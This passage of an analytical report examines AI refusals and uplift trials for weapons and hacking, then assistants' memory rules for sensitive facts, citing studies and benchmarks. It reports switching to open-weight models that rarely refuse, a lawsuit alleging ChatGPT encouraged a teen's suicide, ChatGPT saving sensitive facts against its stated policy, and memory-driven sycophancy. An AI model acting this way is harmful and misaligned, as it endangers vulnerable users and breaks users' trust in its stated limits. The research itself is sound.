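Unlike the laboratory trial, this one left the models' ordinary safeguards in place, and 89.6% of the participants who used models gave no sign of having trouble with the safeguards. Some may have been refused without mentioning it. Still, novices got a lot of help despite the safeguards of mid-2025. That could mean refusals are futile, or that they were far too weak at the time.

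Zhang and colleagues suggest that a plausible but wrong answer could deter a determined person better than a refusal, because someone who is refused knows to look elsewhere. The wrong answer would also mislead any honest scientist who asked the same question, and she would have no reason to check it.

How much a model helps someone plan an attack may also depend on the type of weapon. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), most of them at Amazon, had non-experts write plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Some worked with a search engine, some had a model from the start, and others wrote a plan without a model and revised it with one the next day. Specialists who didn't know which group had written each plan scored it for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success.

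The team confirmed a material benefit only for radiological attacks. This is some reason to set refusals separately for each kind of weapon, although there may have been benefits the team failed to confirm. The participants also wrote plans without carrying them out, and the laboratory trial shows how much can go wrong between a plan and a finished product.

For *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 40 people with experience of penetration testing, which means attacking a computer system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. They paired people with similar experience and gave one person in each pair a model. Everyone then spent eight hours on identical copies of a test network. Those with the model found more genuine weaknesses and reached more machines, although the highest individual score went to someone without it. Working alone, the same model failed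 to gain a foothold on any internal machine.

People with access to the model tested far more systems without permission than those who lacked it. A helpful model can therefore lead even well-meaning professionals to overstep, and a filter aimed at malicious requests may not catch this.

All four trials compared people who had a model with people who didn't. A direct test of the second claim would give one group a strict model and another a lenient one. Until someone runs that test, the best estimate is that refusals could take away a lot of help with computer-based work and an uncertain, probably smaller, amount of help with laboratory work. The biology trials also used models from mid-2025, and current models are much more capable, so refusals probably withhold more help now.

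### Can people get the same help elsewhere?

A common objection to strict refusals is that the information is already in textbooks, on websites or in other models. Open-weight models are a particular problem because people can run them on their own computers, where no company's classifier checks the conversation. In the biology tests by Marshall's team, the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.1 rarely refused the restricted prompts that Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always refused, so someone Claude turned away could switch to DeepSeek.

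Yu's team used a model from DeepSeek partly because it could support authorised security work without frequent interruptions. Criminals can likewise choose a model because it rarely refuses.

The trials partly support the objection. In the laboratory, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. In Zhang's study, everyone received the key scientific paper for a long virology task, and models made no clear difference to the scores (0.58 without them, 0.53 with them). The models may have been useful mainly for finding the right source, which these participants already had. This result is only suggestive, because the team accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models refused some requests.

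The usual reply is that a model does more than supply facts. Unlike a textbook, it can look at someone's failed experiment and explain what went wrong. Gupta and colleagues argue that a model can reduce the time, skill and judgement a non-expert needs to turn scattered information into a coherent plan. In January, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expressed a similar worry about a world in which everyone has a "superintelligent genius in their pocket" (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

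Zhang's results support this reply. The control group had the same internet access but did much worse on seven of the eight sets of tasks. An automated analysis of what participants wrote suggested that models helped most by correcting major errors. They raised the share of responses with such a correction by an estimated 37 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 6 to 67.

Whether the objection succeeds therefore depends on what the assistant refuses. Withholding a fact that is in any undergraduate textbook protects almost nobody. Refusing to spend several hours helping someone troubleshoot a dangerous procedure could prevent a lot of harm, at least until an open-weight model can help equally well. Anthropic's refusals to answer conceptual biology questions are probably among the least useful for safety.

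How much harm a refusal prevents also depends on who is asking. A state-backed group can compare ten models and run its own, but someone in a suicidal crisis may not look further after one assistant declines to give instructions and offers a helpline instead. The availability of the same information elsewhere is a much weaker argument against refusing the person in crisis.

### Less harm in the world

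Companies' misuse reports show that people use AI assistants for harmful purposes. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, ranging from fake dating apps used for fraud to surveillance systems for tracking dissidents. The people behind them included suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals and spyware sellers. According to Basu's *Anthropic report* (2026), one operation linked to Iran used Claude to help target US naval forces.

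A case like this can prove that someone with harmful aims got help despite the safeguards, but not how much harm the help caused. Anthropic tries to estimate this by asking how much AI added to an operation's speed, scale and depth, though nobody can observe the same operation without AI for comparison.

The reports show even less about how much harm refusals prevent. If Claude refuses a request and the person gives up, there is no operation to investigate. Anthropic also chose its cases because they were notable and says they aren't typical, so counting them wouldn't show whether misuse is rising or falling.

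Only one of the cases involved Fable or the more restricted Mythos models, and it was a case of illicit distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Stricter filters may explain this, but Fable was also available for only the last few months of the period. Misuse of it may also have been harder to detect, or criminals may have been satisfied with older models.

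The report also describes monitoring as a safeguard other than refusal. Anthropic found these operations by investigating how people were using Claude, then stopped them and, where appropriate, shared what it knew with the authorities. Monitoring can catch a harmful pattern across many innocent-looking requests without blocking other people who make similar ones, but it requires the company to keep records of what people do.

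Lawsuits describe individual harm in more detail. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*, they allege that ChatGPT encouraged him over several months, advised him on how to proceed and offered to help write a note.

A court can examine the conversations in a case like this and decide whether the company is legally responsible for one person's death. A ruling against the company would be important evidence that harmful answers can have terrible consequences, but it wouldn't show how often they do or how many deaths a stricter model would prevent.

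The alleged replies also aren't evidence that the policy was too permissive. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges that its systems sometimes failed to behave as intended in sensitive situations, and lists long conversations among the areas to improve. If a model breaks its existing rules after months of conversation, the remedy is to make it follow them more reliably, which needn't involve refusing more harmless requests.

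Even years of records would provide little evidence of whether strict refusals prevent the rarest and worst harms. Suppose that AI-assisted attacks with mass casualties would happen on average once every 20 years without strict refusals and once every 40 years with them. The chance of a decade with no attack would be about 61% without the refusals and 78% with them. Since a decade with no attack is likely either way, it would be weak evidence that the refusals worked, even though they had halved the average rate of attacks.

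The case for strict refusals on weapons therefore rests mostly on expected harm, as in the earlier calculation of when the benefits of tightening outweigh the drawbacks. This is a reasonable basis for a decision, since it would be absurd to wait for an attack to get better evidence.

### When weak filters hold back a whole model

Strict filters can also benefit harmless users if the alternative is no access to the model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei argues that whether people can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards and how they test them. He also discloses that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, and delayed some launches, until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Johnson reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to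 address security* (2026) that the company had found these classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

Johnson's article conflates the release pause with another decision in the same essay, to delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for Anthropic's next model from November to January. No particular incident prompted that delay, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, points out that it also doesn't affect the Claude models people already use. Of the two decisions, the release pause is the one relevant to refusals, because Anthropic made it after judging its filters inadequate.

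A false refusal withholds one answer from one person, but pausing a release withholds every answer the new model would have improved, even from people who never ask about biology or hacking. Suppose the current model can complete 75 of a user's 100 tasks and a new one can complete 80. If a strict filter on the new model wrongly blocks 1% of her tasks, she still completes about 79, or about four more than she would while waiting for a paused release.

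If the filter blocks half of a biologist's tasks, the new model would complete only 40. But if the older model takes over the blocked requests, and its own filters allow the work, she completes about 77 or 78, so she too is slightly better off with the strict release. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a company might reasonably launch a model with overly cautious filters and loosen them later, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's biology blocks.

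The argument depends on whether the company is right that it couldn't safely release the model with looser filters. Anthropic itself decides what counts as safe, and a company could use the same reasoning to excuse almost any number of false refusals. Holding back a model also prevents misuse of only that model, so the benefit is smaller if a competitor has already released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards.

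## What do assistants decline to remember, and do they keep to it?

Claude doesn't store facts about health, religion, politics and similar topics unless the user turns on a setting for them. OpenAI once made a similar promise about ChatGPT, but ChatGPT saved some of these facts without being asked. OpenAI's help page no longer includes the promise. Google's and Meta's published rules mostly restrict how their assistants use sensitive facts, not whether they keep them. The best evidence on whether assistants follow such rules comes from ChatGPT histories that users donated to researchers. It covers an older version of ChatGPT's memory and no other assistant.

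### Where a limit can act

Suppose a user mentions to an assistant that she takes an antidepressant, and a month later she asks for help planning a holiday. A developer can keep the antidepressant out of the holiday plan at three points:

- When the assistant writes to memory: a storage limit stops it from saving the fact at all.
- When the system retrieves memories: the fact stays in memory, but the system doesn't supply it to this conversation. Claude, for example, doesn't use one project's memory in another project, and users can turn memory off for a single chat.
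- When the model writes its reply: the model has the fact but avoids bringing it up. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option works roughly like this.

Limits on retrieval and limits on mention both restrict how a stored fact is used, but they can fail differently. A limit on retrieval keeps the fact from the model, so the model can't reveal it. Under a limit on mention, the model has the fact and must always follow the instruction not to mention it. Even then, the fact can shape the answer. A holiday plan might include fewer late nights, for example, without the user knowing why.

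Limits on what an assistant saves to memory also leave a gap, because the original conversation still exists. On paid plans, Claude can search a user's past chats. TechRepublic's *Claude Memory Now Follows You Into Cowork* says this search is separate from saved memory and has its own switch. Anthropic excludes incognito chats and chats in which Claude used the person's linked financial accounts, but it lists no exclusion for health or religion. Claude could therefore find a diagnosis in an old chat even if it never saved it to memory.

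For the same reason, removing a fact from ChatGPT takes several steps. OpenAI tells users to delete the saved memory, the chat where they first shared the fact, and any file or connected app that contains it. Even with memory off, ChatGPT can still use some context for safety in rare, high-risk situations.

### Claude's storage limits

Anthropic set out its current rules on 25 August 2026, when it began using one memory for both ordinary chats and Cowork, its product for longer tasks. The rules sort facts into three groups.

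| Kind of fact | Sensitive-topics setting off (the default) | Setting on |
|---|---|---|
| Work, projects, preferences, people and places in the user's life | Saved | Saved |
| Health, race, ethnicity, religious beliefs, politics, gender identity and "other similar areas" | Not saved | Saved, with a notice each time |
| Government ID numbers, financial account numbers, criminal history, immigration status, anything that breaks Anthropic's usage policy | Never saved | Never saved |

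The first time Claude declines to save something sensitive, it shows a one-time notice that lets the user turn on a setting for saving sensitive facts. Once the setting is on, Claude saves these facts as they come up, but it doesn't go back and add older ones. If the user turns the setting off, Claude deletes the sensitive facts it has saved.

Claude saves a sensitive fact only if the app can show the user a notice each time. Older versions of the phone app can't display these notices, so Claude doesn't save sensitive facts there even if the setting is on. The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default* repeats a journalist's objection to the notices, that someone who wants help with a problem may not be reassured by a warning whenever the problem comes up.

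Claude doesn't save the facts in the last row even when the user asks it to. It tells her that it can't, so she at least knows she will have to repeat herself.

A company can allow Claude to remember sensitive topics, but Claude saves nothing in those categories for an employee until that employee turns the setting on. The company's administrators can't read what it saves. But if an administrator turns memory off for the whole company, Claude stops using the existing entries without deleting them, and employees can't view or delete them in their settings while memory is off.

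The boundaries of the middle group are unclear. Anthropic describes it with examples such as "your health", while its list of everyday facts includes the people in a user's life. If a user says that her brother has schizophrenia, either description could apply. Preferences can also reveal sensitive facts. A note that someone wants halal restaurants is useful for planning a trip but also suggests the person's religion. How much the rule protects users therefore depends on how Claude classifies ordinary remarks like these, which the published wording doesn't specify.

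### ChatGPT's changing rules

OpenAI began testing memory in ChatGPT in February 2024. In *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), OpenAI said it was taking steps to "steer ChatGPT away from proactively remembering sensitive information", such as health details, unless users explicitly asked it to. This was weaker than a ban, because ChatGPT could still save a diagnosis on request and the word "steer" left room for mistakes.

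Two years later, OpenAI's help page still included the promise that ChatGPT had been trained not to proactively remember sensitive information. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces part of the page as it stood on 23 January 2026. The paper also cites a leaked copy of GPT-5's system prompt, which barred the model from storing facts about race, religion or health unless the user requested it.

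ChatGPT's memory also changed a lot over the same period. At first it kept a list of saved memories, written during conversations. In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process, which it calls "dreaming", that searches past chats for information worth knowing about the user. On 4 June 2026, the company began rolling out a new memory system built on that process, according to *ChatGPT's Memory Is Getting Better, Especially If You're On The Free Tier* (Bonifacic, 2026), published the same day.

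OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which announced the new system, explains how ChatGPT keeps memories current. After a user visits Singapore, for example, ChatGPT updates its note about the planned trip to say that the trip has happened. The announcement sets no rule for sensitive topics. The design also makes a rule like Anthropic's harder to apply. Claude can show a notice when it saves a particular fact, but a process that combines many conversations in the background has no obvious moment to notify the user.

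OpenAI's help page no longer contains the January promise. By late October 2026 it told users that sensitive information "can appear in Memory" if they share it, and advised them to review their settings or use a temporary chat without personalisation. Users can read a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, but it may leave out details that are less relevant or "unsuitable for the summary", so ChatGPT may still remember a diagnosis that doesn't appear there.

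OpenAI used health details as its example of what ChatGPT shouldn't remember unless asked, but ChatGPT can now remember details from conversations about medical records. OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice*, updated on 19 November 2026, covers people who connect ChatGPT to a medical provider, Apple Health or Android Health Connect. If they have memory on, ChatGPT can form memories from conversations that use those records and use them in later chats. Users can prevent this by turning memory off or using a temporary chat. OpenAI doesn't use the connected data to target ads.

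Anthropic made the opposite choice for a comparable feature, linked financial accounts. Once Claude has used them in a chat, it is supposed to save nothing from that chat and never search it later. OpenAI's choice isn't unreasonable, because a person who connects medical records has a stronger reason than most to want an assistant that remembers them. But OpenAI's users have to opt out, whereas Claude's users have to opt in before it saves anything about their health.

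### Gemini and Meta AI

Google's published safeguard for its Gemini assistant mainly restricts when the assistant brings up a fact. In January 2026, Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* announced a feature that draws on a user's connected Google apps. Google aims for Gemini to avoid "proactive assumptions" about sensitive data such as health, but Gemini will discuss this data if the user asks. A user who has emailed a cancer clinic shouldn't get unprompted advice about cancer, although Gemini may still have access to the emails.

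The rules also depend on where people live. Outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, Gemini may use sensitive information from a person's chats for personalisation when Memory is on, according to a version of Google's privacy text that ConductAtlas reproduces. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* lists Memory among the features that, under EU and UK law, rely on the user's consent, which the user can withdraw at any time.

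According to Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI*, Meta can use people's interactions with its assistant, Meta AI, to personalise content and ads across its services, but says it doesn't use conversations about topics such as health, politics and religion to personalise ads. This protects someone who discusses a diagnosis from seeing ads based on it, but doesn't determine whether Meta AI may remember the diagnosis and raise it in a later chat. Meta has also begun to offer an "Incognito Chat" mode in which, it says, its servers process a question only to answer it and store nothing.

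### Sensitive data under European law

The companies' lists of sensitive topics resemble one in European law. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, bars organisations from processing certain special categories of personal data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. The categories are:

- race and ethnicity
- political views
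- religion and philosophical convictions
- belonging to a trade union
- genetic information
- fingerprints and other biometric data, when used to identify someone
- health
- sex life and sexual orientation

Anthropic's middle group includes health, race, ethnicity, religion and politics, which are all in Article 9, and gender identity, which Article 9 doesn't name. Anthropic doesn't mention trade unions, genetics or sexual orientation, though "other similar areas" could include them. Its strictest group includes bank account numbers, immigration status and other things that aren't in Article 9. This makes sense if the aim is to prevent fraud or serious trouble with the authorities, since a thief can do more with an account number than with someone's political opinions.

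The law defines ordinary personal data much more broadly, as any information about an identifiable person, including a user's name or job. An assistant that stored no such data would be almost useless, so a high share of personal data in memory isn't a sign of failure. The share in the special categories is more informative, but even a memory in one of them doesn't prove that a company broke the law, because the user may have consented.

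### What researchers found in ChatGPT's memory

ChatGPT users can export their conversation histories, and for a time these exports recorded each memory ChatGPT saved. Three research groups have used donated exports to check what it remembered.

Dash and colleagues recruited 80 people, mostly in the United States and Europe, through the research platform Prolific. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, looked for health information in the histories of 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Garimella, in *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, labelled 12,112 memories in a first analysis that took a few hours and cost less than $10.

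| | Dash and colleagues | Zaman and Hoque | Garimella |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users with at least one memory | 65 | 766 | 766 |
| Memories | 2,050 | 7,051 logs | 12,112 |
| Model that labelled them | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-5 |
| Saved without a request | 96% | 95% | 99.4% |
| Sensitive content | 7% in a special category under the GDPR | 3.6% with high or extreme health privacy risk | 0.7% "highly sensitive" |

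Zaman and Hoque's participants are almost certainly the same people as Garimella's. Both analyses use the same data collection and report exactly 766 users with memories. Their memory counts differ, probably because Zaman and Hoque grouped memories from the same conversation. The three studies therefore provide only two independent samples.

In all three analyses, ChatGPT saved nearly every memory without the user asking it to. Dash and colleagues searched the message before each memory for phrases such as "remember" or "add to memory", and found them in only 84 of 2,050 cases. The phrases they list are English, but nearly half of the users with memories wrote mainly in other languages, so the search may have missed some requests. Zaman and Hoque also searched for phrases in Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu and allowed for typing errors, yet got almost the same result.

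OpenAI told users that ChatGPT might save useful details without being asked, so automatic saving didn't break the company's rules. Zaman and Hoque still present it as a conflict with OpenAI's claim that users are in control. The important question is how many of the automatic memories were sensitive.

Garimella found that about 65% of memories contained nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a working habit, such as a wish for short answers. In Dash's sample, 28% contained personal data, most often names or details of the person's economic, social or cultural identity.

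The 7% of memories in special categories comes to about 144, most of them about health. One was a note in Italian that the user had rheumatoid arthritis. Users requested 84 of the memories, and even if all 84 were in these categories, ChatGPT saved about 60 sensitive ones on its own. Among participants, 54% had at least one memory in a special category, and 35% had at least one about their health.

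These figures depend on GPT-4o's labels, which are imperfect. On a sample of 100 memories, the model agreed with the human reviewers 74% of the time on average, while the reviewers agreed with each other 88% of the time. If GPT-4o wrongly put 3% of ordinary memories into a special category, that would account for almost 3 of the 7 percentage points. But an error of that size would still leave about 4 points, and some of the examples clearly do belong in a special category.

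In Garimella's examples, ChatGPT saved one person's list of six psychiatric and other medicines, mostly with doses, and another person's details of missed mortgage payments. A student typed a working username and password to get help with database homework, and ChatGPT stored them even though nobody needed it to remember them afterwards.

Garimella's 0.7% is much lower than Dash's 7% mainly because it covers a narrower category. It includes 84 memories, from 46 users, about things such as addiction, domestic violence, immigration status or a mental health crisis. An ordinary allergy is health data under the GDPR but wouldn't count here. Garimella checked only some of the labels by hand, so 0.7% is a rough estimate.

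### Did ChatGPT avoid the most sensitive facts?

Counting sensitive memories shows that the rule sometimes failed, but not how often it worked. Perhaps users disclosed thousands of diagnoses and ChatGPT declined to save nearly all of them. To find out, one needs the equivalent of a catch rate:

catch rate for memory = sensitive facts not saved ÷ sensitive facts disclosed

None of the researchers calculated this. Zaman and Hoque come closest, because they scored conversations and memories on the same scale of health privacy risk. The last column below shows their counts of memory logs divided by their counts of conversations.

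| Health privacy risk | Conversations | Memory logs | Memory logs per 100 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 141,229 | 5,760 | 4.1 |
| Low, such as diet or exercise | 25,376 | 911 | 3.6 |
| Moderate, such as current symptoms | 5,920 | 124 | 2.1 |
| High or extreme, such as a named clinic, HIV or addiction | 6,532 | 256 | 3.9 |

ChatGPT saved little from any kind of conversation, but it does not appear to have saved less when the health information was riskier. The top and bottom rows have nearly equal rates, whereas the bottom rate should be much lower if ChatGPT had been especially careful with the most sensitive health facts. Only the rate for current symptoms is clearly lower, possibly because symptoms pass and OpenAI also told ChatGPT not to store short-lived facts.

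High or extreme risk makes up 3.6% of both conversations and memories in Zaman and Hoque's counts, which doesn't support their conclusion that memory disproportionately keeps high-risk diagnoses. They argue more convincingly that memory changes facts. For example, someone asks about a cough in one conversation, and ChatGPT records that the user "experiences a persistent dry cough", which makes a passing problem look like a lasting trait. Memory can also join a person's age, job, town and illness in one short note, which would identify them more easily than the same details scattered over a year of chats.

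The table is only a rough test. A high-risk conversation can produce a harmless memory about something else, so the last column doesn't measure the share of sensitive facts that ChatGPT saved. Some of the conversations may also predate the memory feature or come from people who had turned it off. But these problems affect every row, so they are very unlikely to be hiding a strong filter on sensitive facts.

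Zaman and Hoque report that 41% of memory logs contained health disclosures, but this figure is unreliable. 82% of the same logs got the lowest risk score, which their scale reserves for cases with no personal health data, so the two figures can't both be right. Much of the 41% consists of facts such as age or occupation, which the model classified as health information when they appeared to give context to a medical question. The risk scores imply a figure of about 18%, close to the 21% of conversations that disclosed something about health.

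### Facts that the rules don't cover

Some of the most personal memories fall outside every category on the companies' lists. Dash and colleagues found that 52% of memories recorded something about the user's state of mind, usually a wish or goal. One noted a fear of failure over career decisions, and another that the user felt lonely despite having friends and family. Neither is clearly health information, but many people would consider both more private than a gluten allergy, which is.

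Information about other people is a second gap. Garimella found that 703 memories, from more than a quarter of the users, identified someone else. They included children's names and ages, spouses' employers and the behaviour of former partners. Those people don't know that ChatGPT has the information and can't open the user's settings to delete it. A setting like Claude's doesn't give them a choice either, because the user decides for everyone she mentions.

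Assistants can also infer facts that the user never stated. Dash and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether each memory followed from what the person had written. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased and 14% as reasonable inferences, and found little or no support for the remaining 9%. Some of that 9% probably came from uploaded files that GPT-4o had no access to. A request for bands like Nirvana became a note that the user likes Nirvana, which is harmless. The same kind of inference could turn a question about HIV into a note that the user has it, so a storage limit has to cover what the assistant infers as well as what the user says.

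### How donated data can mislead

People who donate their histories aren't typical users. The participants worked on crowdsourcing sites, knew how to export their data and were willing to let researchers see it. Dash and colleagues also required at least 100 conversations and 90 days of use. Heavy users give ChatGPT more chances to save something sensitive, which could raise the share of people affected. But someone who has discussed an affair or a crime with ChatGPT is probably less likely to donate, or may delete those chats first.

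The memories found in an export can also differ from what ChatGPT currently remembers, because the researchers identified them by looking for the moment in each conversation when ChatGPT updated its list. This method would count a memory the user had since deleted, as long as the chat remained, and miss a memory whose original chat was gone.

The samples also pool memories from a long period. Zaman and Hoque's participants donated everything from their first use of ChatGPT up to February 2026, and Dash's paper appeared that month. The totals count failures from 2024 and 2026 equally, so they can't show whether OpenAI's training improved. The researchers also saw only the saved-memory list. From April 2025, ChatGPT could also draw on past chats through dreaming, and the exports don't show what information it gathered that way.

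Users may not have noticed what ChatGPT was saving. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that ChatGPT would notify users when it updated a memory, but when Zaman and Hoque tried this, the notification didn't always appear. They don't report how often it was missing.

The most serious limitation is that all three analyses cover OpenAI's older saved memories, which the company has since replaced as the default. Users can still choose the older system where the option is available. To the best of Zaman and Hoque's knowledge, exports no longer include memory entries, so outsiders can't easily repeat the work on the current system. OpenAI's help page also no longer contains a promise that the current system could be tested against.

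### Claude's rules remain untested in these studies

None of these researchers examined Claude. Dash and colleagues published before Anthropic's August rules existed. Zaman and Hoque, who were still updating their paper in September, looked in Claude for a memory field like ChatGPT's and didn't find one. They leave a comparison between assistants to future research. Anthropic says it evaluates memory to help keep users safe, but its help page includes no results.

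ChatGPT's record is a reason not to assume that assistants follow such rules, since OpenAI also had a written policy and trained its model to follow it. But that record isn't strong evidence that Claude fails in the same way. Anthropic's rule is more specific, and if users have the setting off and see a sensitive fact in memory, they can tell immediately that something has gone wrong.

Claude's rules should also be easier to check than ChatGPT's current memory. Users can read every topic Claude has saved, and Anthropic says exports include all memory data. A tester could open new accounts, mention 100 sensitive facts and 100 ordinary ones in natural conversations, and count how many of each Claude saves with the setting off and then on. Without the ordinary facts, an assistant that remembered nothing would get a perfect score. The test should include hard cases, such as a brother's diagnosis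 or a preference for halal food, because a model is more likely to make mistakes on these than on a plain statement like "I have diabetes".

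## What do users gain and lose when sensitive facts are not stored?

A storage limit keeps a fact out of every later conversation, including the ones where it would have helped. The user loses less if the assistant asks for the missing fact, and gains more if the assistant would otherwise have brought it up where it didn't belong.

Suppose a woman takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and mentions it to her assistant while asking about travel insurance. Six weeks later she asks whether St John's wort, a herbal remedy, might lift her mood over the winter. The herb can make warfarin less effective, which raises the risk of a blood clot. She doesn't mention warfarin again because she doesn't think of a herb as a medicine.

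| Memory rule | She asks about St John's wort | She asks for help with a job application |
|---|---|---|
| No storage | It warns her only if it asks what she takes or adds a general caution | It can't mention warfarin |
| Storage and free use | It can warn her at once | It may mention warfarin |
| Storage and a use limit | It warns her if it decides the fact is relevant | It shouldn't mention warfarin, but could |

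If the assistant has stored nothing about her medicines, a careful one will say that the herb interacts with many medicines and ask which ones she takes. She can answer in a few seconds. A careless assistant will recommend a dose without asking. If she later asks why it forgot, she shouldn't rely on the answer, because a model can give a fluent but wrong account of its own memory rules.

Under a use limit such as "don't bring up health unless the user does", the outcome depends on whether the model treats a question about a herb as bringing up health. If it doesn't, the assistant won't mention the one fact that matters, even though it is stored.

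A rough formula gives the benefit of storing a fact:

harm avoided = n × (a − b) × H

Here *n* is the number of later questions for which the fact matters, and *H* is the average harm from an answer that ignores it. The chance that an answer takes the fact into account is *a* if the assistant has stored it and *b* if it hasn't. The user may repeat the fact or the assistant may ask for it, so *b* can be well above zero. If *b* is as high as *a*, the storage limit only makes the user do some extra typing.

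### Does the assistant ask for what it doesn't know?

An assistant that lacks a sensitive fact often asks for it when the question is plainly medical. *Will My Assistant Remember My Allergy?* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied assistants that run on the user's own device and compress their memory to save space. With the whole conversation in memory, the assistant recalled a penicillin allergy 97% of the time. After compression, it did so at most 1% of the time. In 99% of the failures, it asked the user for the missing information instead of making up a drug to recommend.

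Zhu and colleagues still treat this as a safety risk because it makes the user responsible for remembering. These assistants deleted information to save space rather than to protect privacy, but the user ends up in the same position.

Someone who asks what to take for a sinus infection practically invites a question about allergies. Other questions give the assistant much less reason to ask. *Keep It InMind* (2026) tests whether assistants connect a stored fact to a later question that only indirectly involves it:

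- A user with a tree nut allergy asks about macarons, which usually contain almond flour.
- A user who is experiencing domestic violence asks about temporary accommodation, and a good answer would include shelters.
- A user with a pending application for US residency asks for travel advice. Leaving the country without permission could jeopardise the application.

In the last case, b is probably close to zero, because few assistants would ask everyone who wants travel advice about their immigration status. Claude also never saves immigration status, even when Anthropic's setting for sensitive topics is turned on. The rule may well be right, given how much trouble such a record could cause, but it disadvantages some of the people it protects.

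Storing a fact doesn't guarantee that the assistant will use it, so a is also below 1. *MedMemoryBench* (2026) put 87 safety-critical health questions to Letta, a memory system for AI agents, which answered 60 (69%) correctly. It did worst, at 58%, on questions where the answer had to respect a patient-specific constraint. The questions came from only five patient samples, and other memory systems might do better or worse. Even so, a user who assumes her assistant will always remember the warfarin could be less safe than one who knows it won't.

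### Does knowing the user make advice safer?

*Personalized Safety in LLMs*, a 2025 conference paper by Wu, Sun and colleagues, tested six models on 14,000 scenarios about subjects such as health, money and relationships. In one, a user asks whether to leave a partner of five years whom she still loves. Each model answered once with only the question and once with the question and a profile of up to ten facts about the user, including age, job, health, mental health and any history of self-harm. With the profile, the average safety rating rose from 2.8 to 4.0 out of 5.

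Part of that rise comes from how safety was defined. One of the three criteria was how well the answer fitted the user's circumstances, and an answer written without knowing them could hardly do well on that. The profile also included far more than health, so an assistant that stored age, job and marital status but not health information would lose less than the full 1.2 points.

The same paper suggests that an assistant could get much of the benefit by asking users questions. Wu and colleagues built a system that picks the most useful questions for each request and stops when it has enough information. It asked 2.7 questions on average and raised safety ratings by up to 31.6%, compared with 43.2% for the full profile. Answering three questions is little trouble for a one-off decision such as leaving a partner, but it would be tiresome for routine requests such as recipes.

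In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) found that generic advice suits some people much worse than others. They collected answers to health and finance questions from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Another model judged the same answers with and without a description of the person asking. Without the description, it rated the answers 5 out of 7, or "safe". With the description, the rating fell to 3, or "somewhat unsafe", for highly vulnerable people, such as someone with little money, a chronic illness and nobody to help them. For people with few vulnerabilities, it stayed the same or rose slightly.

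They then added one, three or five facts about the person to each question. One version used the facts that users said they would be most likely to mention, and the other used the facts that professionals considered most relevant. Neither version fully closed the gap. The most vulnerable people therefore have the most to lose if an assistant knows nothing about them, but remembering a few facts wouldn't be enough to make the advice safe.

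An AI judge produced these ratings, and Kempermann and colleagues call the study exploratory and warn against relying on the exact numbers. In both papers, the model received neatly written, up-to-date facts in the prompt, whereas an assistant's memory is messier.

### What goes wrong when assistants remember?

Stored facts can get into answers where they don't belong. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models a short list of memories about a user along with a new question, and tested for two kinds of failure. In the first, a memory from one part of the user's life distorts an answer about another. In the second, called sycophancy, the model uses a stored belief or trait as a reason to agree with the user when the question calls for an objective answer. A third set of questions needed the memories, so a model couldn't do well overall by ignoring them.

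The median model failed 53% of the unrelated-topic tests and about 98% of the sycophancy tests. These figures are a poor guide to everyday use because the researchers searched for combinations of memories and questions that would make models fail. They also counted a test as failed if any of three replies went wrong, so a model with a 53% failure rate could have gone wrong in as few as about 18% of its replies.

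The differences between models tell us more:

| Model | Failed by using an unrelated memory | Failed by agreeing too readily | Failed to use a helpful memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 59% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 88% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 88% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 100% | 4% |

GPT-4o kept most unrelated memories out of its answers, but it also left out more than half of the helpful ones. Opus 4.5 used nearly all the helpful memories and far fewer unrelated ones than Gemini did, so a model can be good at both using helpful memories and leaving out unrelated ones.

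Supplying fewer memories reduced the failures but made the assistant less useful. Pulipaka and colleagues tried supplying only memories close enough in meaning to the question. At the strictest threshold they report, unrelated-memory failures fell from 50% to 0% and sycophancy from 88% to 14%. But the share of helpful memories that the assistant failed to use properly rose from 20% to 97%. Letting a separate model choose the memories raised that share only from 19% to 27%, but it also cut unrelated-memory failures less, from 50% to 31%, and barely changed sycophancy.

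A limit on storing facts about health or religion would not stop an assistant from using other memories in the wrong context. In *BenchPreS*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave ten models user profiles that included preferences such as a humorous tone or a nickname, then asked for formal messages to people such as tax officials and loan officers. One model began a loan application with "Hey there, Financial Wizard!"

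A use limit did help. For four models, the team added an instruction to apply only the preferences that suited the task.

| Model | Unsuitable preferences applied, before | Unsuitable preferences applied, after | Suitable preferences applied, before | Suitable preferences applied, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
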